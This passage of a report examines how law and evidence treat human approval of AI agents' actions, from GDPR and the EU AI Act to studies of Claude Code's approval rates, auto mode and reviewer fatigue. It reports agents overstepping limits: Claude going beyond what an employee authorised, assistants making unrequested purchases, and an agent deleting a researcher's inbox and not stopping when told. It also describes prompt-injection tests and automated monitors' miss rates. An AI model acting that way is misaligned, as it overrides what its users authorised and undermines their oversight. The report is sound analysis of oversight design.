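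Some features of emergency access should not carry over to the accounts agent. Microsoft advises exempting at least one emergency account from multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, because that check may have failed. Being locked out of every system can be worse than the risk of a weaker login. An invoice can usually wait for a manager, so the agent has no similar reason to skip approval. A fraudster can also trigger a request to raise the agent's limit by sending an invoice above it, which is a reason for someone to check the supplier's claim independently before the manager decides.

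A rarely used function is also easy to remove. The manager could change the limit by hand in the banking software twice a year with a few minutes' work. The agent would no longer need the permission, and the assessor could leave the function out of the agent's profile without assuming that the manager reads requests carefully.

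## How European, British and Californian law classify systems with human sign-off

How often a system uses a function makes little difference under the main laws on automated decisions, because a single automated refusal can bring a company under them. Human sign-off matters more. Under EU and UK data protection law and California's privacy rules, real human involvement can take a decision out of the regulated category. The EU's AI Act instead classifies a system by its purpose, then requires human oversight if it is high-risk.

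The accounts agent is a poor test of these laws because it mostly pays companies, whereas data protection law protects people, and the AI Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. A better test is a hypothetical bank whose system scores 50 loan applicants a day, ranks them and recommends lending to the top 30. A clerk can change any result before the bank tells the applicants. In a month with 20 working days, the clerk approves 18 of the daily rankings unchanged and changes the results for five people across the other two, thus agreeing with the system on 995 of 1,000 applications.

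### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice divided the article into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples of such decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

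The law prohibits a decision that meets all three conditions unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Human involvement before a decision can therefore keep that decision outside Article 22, while involvement afterwards is a safeguard for people affected by an automated decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, similarly separates review that determines whether a decision is "solely automated" from review as a compliance task.

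A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, which require human involvement to be meaningful. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The Court took the same view in SCHUFA, though Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change this reading.

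Regulators enforce the article. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported on a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently closed some accounts after persistently low reviews. The Dutch authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them. Uber has appealed.

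### The SCHUFA judgment

Cases are harder when a person does take part. SCHUFA is a German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts their behaviour from the group's. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

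That defence resembles the claim that the accounts agent can't pay anyone because a clerk has to agree first. If the Court had accepted it, SCHUFA's score would have been only a preparatory step, and Article 22 could have applied only to the lender. The Court rejected it in December 2023, reasoning as follows:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so it met the condition about automated processing.
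3. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The score itself therefore affected people significantly.

Producing a score is thus itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court didn't examine how carefully anyone at the lender had read OQ's application because, on this reasoning, SCHUFA had already made the relevant decision.

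The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the automated decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't know enough about the score to give one. In a later case, C-203/22, the Court held that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that claims a trade secret must now put the claim to the authority or court instead of using it to refuse an explanation.

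Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely lenders followed the score. If they had often departed from it, the score might not have counted as the decision. The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The Court's argument about a gap in protection also concerned three parties, whereas a bank that scores its own applicants should be able to explain its system, so it is less certain how far the judgment applies to the bank in the loan example.

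### The UK's "meaningful human involvement" test

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The amended law, still officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

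Being in the category now has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A company can usually make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

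*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes what makes human involvement meaningful. Under this guidance, the reviewer should assess each decision while it can still be changed, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data and factors behind the result. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

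Occasional spot checks don't count either. If the bank's clerk examined one application in ten, the other 900 decisions each month would have no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also expects companies to record how the reviewer took part.

Software isn't making its own decision when it applies a fixed rule that a person chose in advance. In the ICO's example, a shop decides which payment cards to accept, and software applies that rule without evaluating anyone. The loan system does make its own decision, because it uses personal information to evaluate how likely each applicant is to repay.

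EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making because it leaves out systems with meaningful human involvement. This concern is reasonable if reviewers follow a system's advice too readily. But LOTI notes that other rules still require human review and transparency for many of the excluded decisions.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions isn't final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement.

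### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decision-making technology will apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, says the requirements apply only when a business uses the technology for a significant decision.

According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

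- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clerk who looked only at the ranking would fail the second part, even with full authority to change it. A business that meets all three parts avoids the duties that come with the technology, such as telling people about it before using it. The test therefore gives businesses a reason to keep a real reviewer only while that costs less than complying with those duties.

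However, the test may not apply to much bank lending, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law.

### Purpose first and oversight second in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is such a product itself, or has a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

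Classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), assessors look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider that sells a product for almost any use can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in one line of its terms of service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks that excluding those uses consistently across all these documents may be a high bar. A bank that bought a general office agent and adapted it to rank borrowers could take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the intended purpose.

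Requiring human sign-off doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft guidelines, under which a provider can't get a system labelled low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 14 already requires human oversight of every high-risk system. Complying with Article 14 therefore can't release a provider from Article 14, so the AI Act avoids the circularity problem in much the same way as Srivastava's rule.

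Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties don't generally require someone to approve every output, so a system can comply without an approval gate.

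The bank doesn't have to meet these requirements yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The amendment left the human oversight obligations unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Their final version is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines*.

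### Exceptions for narrow, preparatory and reviewed tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions. The bank could use AI for several jobs that might qualify:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | It copies figures from payslips into a form |
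| It improves the result of work a person has already finished | It tidies the wording of a loan officer's completed assessment |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review" | It flags cases in which an officer departed from usual practice |
| It performs a preparatory task | It translates an applicant's documents before an officer reads them |

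The second and third conditions depend on a person having already done the work, whereas in the loan example the system produces its assessment first and the clerk responds to it. The type of human involvement can help show that a system meets one of the conditions, according to Data Protection Report, but the draft guidelines interpret all four narrowly.

The ranking system wouldn't qualify for the exemption, whatever the clerk did, because Article 6(3) denies it to any Annex III system that profiles people, and predicting whether applicants will repay is profiling. The bank couldn't avoid this by splitting the system into several agents either. Freshfields, a law firm, reads the draft as exempting only components that are genuinely separable, perform strictly procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. An agent that converted payslips into data solely for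 the ranking agent might therefore still be part of the high-risk system.

The Commission can change these boundaries by adding or modifying conditions in Article 6(3) or, if separate requirements are met, by amending the list in Annex III.

### The loan clerk under each set of rules

If the bank operated in all three places, the clerk's work would affect the system's legal category under three sets of rules, but not under the AI Act.

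| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | If the clerk reviews properly | If the clerk approves without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Probably outside, unless the score itself counts as the decision | Prohibited unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force; ICO guidance not final | Outside | Usually allowed, with safeguards |
| California's rules | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Outside | Covered, unless the data is exempt |
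| EU AI Act | Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027 | High-risk | High-risk, and the bank may be breaching its oversight duties |

The first three sets of rules resemble a rating of the system as deployed, except that the clerk's presence alone isn't enough for a lighter classification. If the clerk stops reading applications, the decisions become regulated again, even if the software is unchanged. The AI Act is closer to counting the function in full and recording the safeguard separately. Under either approach, the bank can't get a lighter classification by using the clerk and then keep it after removing the clerk.

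The requirements for the reviewer overlap a great deal:

| | UK draft guidance | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Authority to make or change it | Authority to oversee, including power to override the output |
| Competence | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Training, and awareness of automation bias |
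| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Real influence | Review that has an actual impact, before the decision takes effect | A decision based on the reviewer's own analysis | A practical ability to intervene or stop the system |

The loan clerk's 99.5% rate of agreement with the system doesn't settle whether the clerk meets these requirements because, as with the accounts clerk, it could mean that the system makes few mistakes or that the clerk pays little attention. The ICO warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The bank would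 therefore need records of what the clerk read and why the clerk agreed. It should also check how much time the clerk has, since reviewing 50 applicants in an hour leaves 72 seconds for each.

The clerk must also review the applicants whom the system recommends refusing. A clerk who checks only the 30 recommended for loans will never see the other 20. That would leave 400 refusals a month with no human involvement, even though a clerk had signed off every ranking. Approving the whole list with one click would also leave individual decisions without human involvement, because the ICO's criteria apply to each decision about a person.

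Even careful review might not be enough under SCHUFA. The regulators' guidance concerns the quality of the review, while the Court relied on how often the outcome followed the score. A diligent clerk using a very accurate system would agree with it almost every time, so a court could conclude that the score was already the decision. The Court did not address whether good review at the lender would change that.

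It is also unclear how much of a complex model a clerk has to understand. The ICO acknowledges that profiling can be difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge, yet expects them to understand the system's logic. A clerk who knows that the system gives weight to income and missed payments may be able to spot an obvious mistake, but not to work out why it ranked one applicant 30th and another 31st.

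## How much risk human approval removes, and whether the gate stays in place

A reviewer can have all the authority, training and information that these laws call for and still approve a harmful action. The largest body of evidence on how often this happens comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 required users' approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published much of this evidence to explain why it was replacing user approval with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

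### Manual approval compared with auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval requests. A few months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, and the company suggested that many users were clicking through by reflex.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user's approval with checks by a second AI model. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. The second model checks most other actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's requests and the agent's planned action, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

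To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

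| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89.0% |
| At least one of the two | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked. The testers and auto mode therefore tended to miss the same commands, and adding human approval to auto mode would have helped little. People might do better if they saw only the few requests that auto mode couldn't decide, but Anthropic didn't test that.

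Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

If the accounts clerk did no better than the testers, approval would cut the agent's expected loss only from $20,000 to about $17,300 a month. The clerk has some advantages, such as knowing the suppliers and having to answer for mistakes, whereas the testers had no stake in the code. But a well-forged invoice is harder to recognize as dangerous than the command in the study, which was obviously so.

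Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one on how serious the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. If people doing riskier work prefer to approve each step, manual approval will look worse than it is.

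For a third comparison, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take over an agent. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic reviewer in Codex. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

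No people reviewed actions in that test, so it can't show whether auto mode is better than a person. It also doesn't show that auto mode made much difference. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models.

Auto mode did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people catch at least some such actions. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

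In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks involving malicious software packages. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which amounts to removing functions instead of gating them.

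### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Users who approve 97% of an agent's requests could be catching every harmful one or none of them. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 300, which could include all 20 harmful requests or none. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 20 and approve 99.8%, so a high approval rate does not prove that nobody is reading the requests.

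How much risk human approval removes depends on which requests people refuse, and an assessor can measure that only by knowing which ones were harmful. The planted command in Anthropic's experiment is therefore much better evidence than the approval rate. At the testers' catch rate, about 3 of the 300 refusals would stop something harmful and the other 297 would interrupt legitimate work.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, or Claude may have proposed fewer bad actions. The most cautious users may also have changed how they work, so the later figure includes fewer of their decisions.

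Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, since someone may reject a safe plan because they want a different design. But the difference suggests that people engage more with one decision about a whole task than with dozens of small ones. The accounts clerk might likewise pay more attention to a weekly list of proposed payments, with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top, than to 20 separate pop-ups a day.

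### Why people catch more in some studies

People did far better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were "overreach", such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Each participant used one of three designs:

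| Design | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and sends the rest to the person | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules beforehand | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People probably blocked 59.6% here, against 13.6% in Anthropic's study, partly because bad actions were common. Seven of the 18 requests were bad, which gave participants reason to stay alert, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Psychologists have found the same pattern in visual search, where people miss a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, more often when it is rare. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of what would happen, instead of computer commands.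 The clerk gets plain descriptions too, but only one payment in 100 is bad.

"Overreach" is also broader than harm. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 79% of the public posts announcing that they were travelling and 68% of the lounge passes, but only 12% of the calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the calls, but many people would be glad of them, so approving them wasn't always a mistake. These differences support giving credit for human checking separately for each risk, as suggested earlier.

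The rules were less protective than they look. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action individually, though the groups aren't perfectly comparable because Yan recruited some extra participants only for the rules design. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, since no one had to make a decision at the time. People felt about equally in control under all three designs, so an assessor shouldn't rely on reviewers' own sense of how well they are doing.

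### Whether reviewers become less careful over time

Older research gives reason to expect that people will approve some agent requests without reading them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of phone permissions, which found that users paid limited attention and often didn't understand the request. It also summarises studies of security warnings, which found that people notice a warning less the more often they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, says that users of coding agents stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, though their company, Cursor, also offers an automated alternative.

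The best long-run evidence on AI agents is from code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half:

- The share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%.
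- The share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.
- The typical wait between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Comments on specific lines also fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. (The approval rates are much lower than Claude Code's partly because many reviews only leave a comment, without approving or rejecting anything.)

Yu and colleagues checked whether approval rates could have risen for reasons other than less careful review. The submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits this pattern.

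However, the study did not measure the code's quality, and several of the agents received updates during the period. Better code would earn more approvals and fewer comments, because there would be less to criticise. Reviewers approved more and wrote less, but without knowing how many defects they missed, we can't calculate how their catch rate changed. A company could find out whether its own clerk's catch rate is changing by repeating the test with planted invoices every few months.

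### Whether the request reaches a person

Reviewers can refuse only what they see. The catch rate that counts for a rating is therefore a product:

overall catch rate = share of harmful actions that reach a person × share of those that the person refuses.

In the OpenAI tests mentioned earlier, the GPT-5.6 models scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on asking for confirmation. If the accounts agent asked before 98% of bad payments and the clerk refused 75% of those, the overall catch rate would be 0.98 × 0.75 = 73.5%. At 93% it would be about 70%. These losses are small compared with the difference between an attentive and an inattentive clerk, provided the agent is as likely to ask about a bad payment as a good one. It may be less likely to ask about a bad payment if it doesn't recognise the payment as risky.

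There are few figures on that. The model that screened actions for Yan sent all seven overreach actions to the person, along with three of the 11 necessary ones. This is encouraging, but with only seven overreach actions, the miss rate could still be as high as 35%, by the same calculation as for the 29 planted invoices.

In a separate test, Yan had a model sort 120 software tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting things, and simulated a rule that blocked one category at a time. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced that to 11% but caused more unnecessary interruptions. In the remaining errors, the model was confident but wrong. Yan concluded that the sorting wasn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

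Yan also recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to. One incident does not show how often this happens, but it is a real example of the weakness, noted earlier, of a gate that depends on a written instruction.

Research that Anthropic published in February 2026 measured how often Claude Code stops to ask, but not how often it fails to stop when it should. According to The Decoder's report on the research, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting, compared with 35% to offer a choice between approaches and 21% to gather diagnostic information.

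People were also less involved in harder work. Among agents that businesses had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight. In complex tasks, such as writing a compiler, the share was 67%.

### How users and developers remove approval steps

Users may require approval less often as they gain experience with an AI tool. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code use fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% among users with around 750 sessions. If users refused 75% of the harmful actions they were asked to approve, and harmful actions were spread evenly across sessions, human approval would stop about 60% of harmful actions for new users and about 45% for experienced ones.

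Experienced users interrupt Claude in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach may work better for code, which people can revert, than for payments.

The change has possible explanations besides growing trust. Anthropic cautions in its account, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more inclined to automate from the start. Either way, an assessor who observed only new users would overestimate how much approval remains later.

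Users also loosen approval requirements over time in their settings files. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

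*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. The collection doesn't include sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

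A developer can remove a gate for many users at once by changing a default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Enterprise customers kept manual approval for the time being. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A company that gave a lower risk rating in July because its staff approved Claude's actions could have found by September that they no longer approved most of them, although nobody at the company had changed a setting.

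That company's risk may have fallen, since in Anthropic's evidence the automated check caught far more than people did. The rating would still be wrong about why the risk was low. It would need to use the automated check's miss rate instead of the clerk's or programmer's, and someone would have to find out whether that rate holds for the company's own work.

### One-off, blanket and revocable approvals

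"Requires approval" can mean that a person decides every time or that a person decided once, months ago. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues set out to record which actions need approval, whether an approval covers one action or all later ones, and whether the user can revoke it. Their summary of the results focuses on which actions need approval. The entry for Claude Code, for example, lists running commands, editing files and reading files outside the project as needing permission, but omits how long a permission lasts.

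Of the 30 agents studied, 20 had documented ways to pause or stop them while they were running, and four that act autonomously had none. Six of the tools that businesses use to build agents often produced agents that ran without human involvement once an event, such as a new email, triggered them, because people had made their decisions at the design stage. Being able to stop an agent is useful, but it isn't an approval gate, because the action goes ahead unless someone reacts in time.

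In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. The more powerful function therefore gets the longer-lasting approval. Tencent partly makes up for this with monitoring that can trigger a new approval request when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has allowed similar ones before.

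If a payment function lets the clerk tick "always approve this supplier", one decision in March might cover 50 payments by December, including any made after the supplier's bank details changed. An assessor should count a payment as human-approved only if a person sees it, and should check whether a blanket approval expires when something important changes.

Some designs learn from users' past decisions when to ask for approval. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a tired clerk approved everything, the software would send fewer requests, and the gate would weaken fastest where review was already worst.

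### An approval step with a planned end in Utah

Approval can also end on schedule. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Patients | What the physician does | Type of oversight |
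|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Approval gate |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Review after the action |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Sampling |

A risk rating lowered because physicians approve the system's decisions in the first stage would be out of date after the 100th patient, when those decisions would reach patients without a physician's approval.

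The plan sensibly makes clear to everyone in advance when the gate will end, and it restricts the system to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. That restriction limits the harm from a bad choice whether or not a physician is checking.

The early stages also provide only limited evidence of safety. If the physician found no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 patients, and would have recognised any, the state could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% were unsafe. After 500 patients with none, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. But a problem that affected one patient in 1,000 would still have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but would be much less so for drugs that can kill, or for an agent whose rare mistakes cost millions.

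### When a gate is worth crediting

Singapore's framework treats human oversight as a control that organisations have to audit. Besides tracking override rates and response times, IMDA suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These measures take little effort and are worth having, but they are only warning signs. Override rates have the same weakness as the 97% figure. Response times are ambiguous too, since Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision when everything needed their approval and still blocked most of the overreach. If the clerk's response time fell from a minute to five seconds, the company should investigate, but it would need planted invoices to learn whether the catch rate had also fallen.

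Several of IMDA's other recommendations address causes of failure found in the studies. Requests should be short and make the risk clear instead of presenting raw logs. CodeBuddy, for example, explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. Reviewers need training in the mistakes that agents typically make and enough expertise to judge the action. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason before the reviewer approves or rejects. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent attempts something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse by default. The accounts agent's payments would therefore wait if the clerk were ill.

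An assessor who finds these features has reason to think a gate could work. To credit the gate with a particular catch rate, the assessor also needs a test with the same kind of action, a roughly normal workload, and harmful cases about as rare as they are in practice. A company that plants more bad invoices than normal to get an answer sooner should treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate.

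Sometimes a company can improve a gate by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose the clerk, confirming all 400 payments a month, catches half of the four bad ones. Two get through, at a cost of $10,000. The company then lets the agent make 300 payments to long-standing suppliers by itself, and one of the four bad payments is among them. That one now always gets through. Whether the change helps depends on how well the clerk checks the other 100:

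- If the clerk still catches half of the remaining three, 2.5 bad payments get through, costing $12,500.
- If the clerk catches two-thirds, two get through and the cost is the same as before.
- If the clerk catches 80%, 1.6 get through, costing $8,000.

Relaxing approvals therefore helps only if the company chooses the exempt payments well and the clerk uses the extra time to review payments more carefully. Both conditions can be tested. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The example supports that, but also shows that dropping approvals can make things worse.

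The company should base any decision to relax the approvals on whether past payments were correct. A year of approvals is no evidence that the agent is reliable if the clerk was inattentive. The company could compare a sample of completed payments with suppliers' own statements. If 299 payments to long-standing suppliers were all correct, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such payments were wrong. It should also decide in advance what would make it reinstate the approvals, such as a confirmed bad payment, a new version of the model or a change to a supplier's bank details.

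Another option is to have a person set the agent's limits in advance, so that control doesn't depend on sustained attention. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware then checks every action against those terms and blocks anything outside them. The director makes one considered decision a month, and the limits hold even if nobody is watching when the agent makes a mistake. However, the agent could still pay someone the wrong salary if the payment fits within the total.

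## Whether to score the gate separately or inside one number

A company that has measured how well its clerk checks payments must still decide how to include the result in the agent's rating. It could adjust one overall score, or record the agent's functions and the clerk's performance separately. One score is easier to use, but several published formulas let an assessor lower the score for human approval in more than one place, so the same clerk's checks can be counted twice.

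### How OWASP scores a flaw in an agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates security flaws in agents from 0 to 10. The current version appears to be 0.8, released in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

An assessor starts with a base score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. AIVSS adds an uplift, because an agent that can plan, remember and use tools may turn a small flaw into a large loss. It then multiplies the total by a factor for mitigations:

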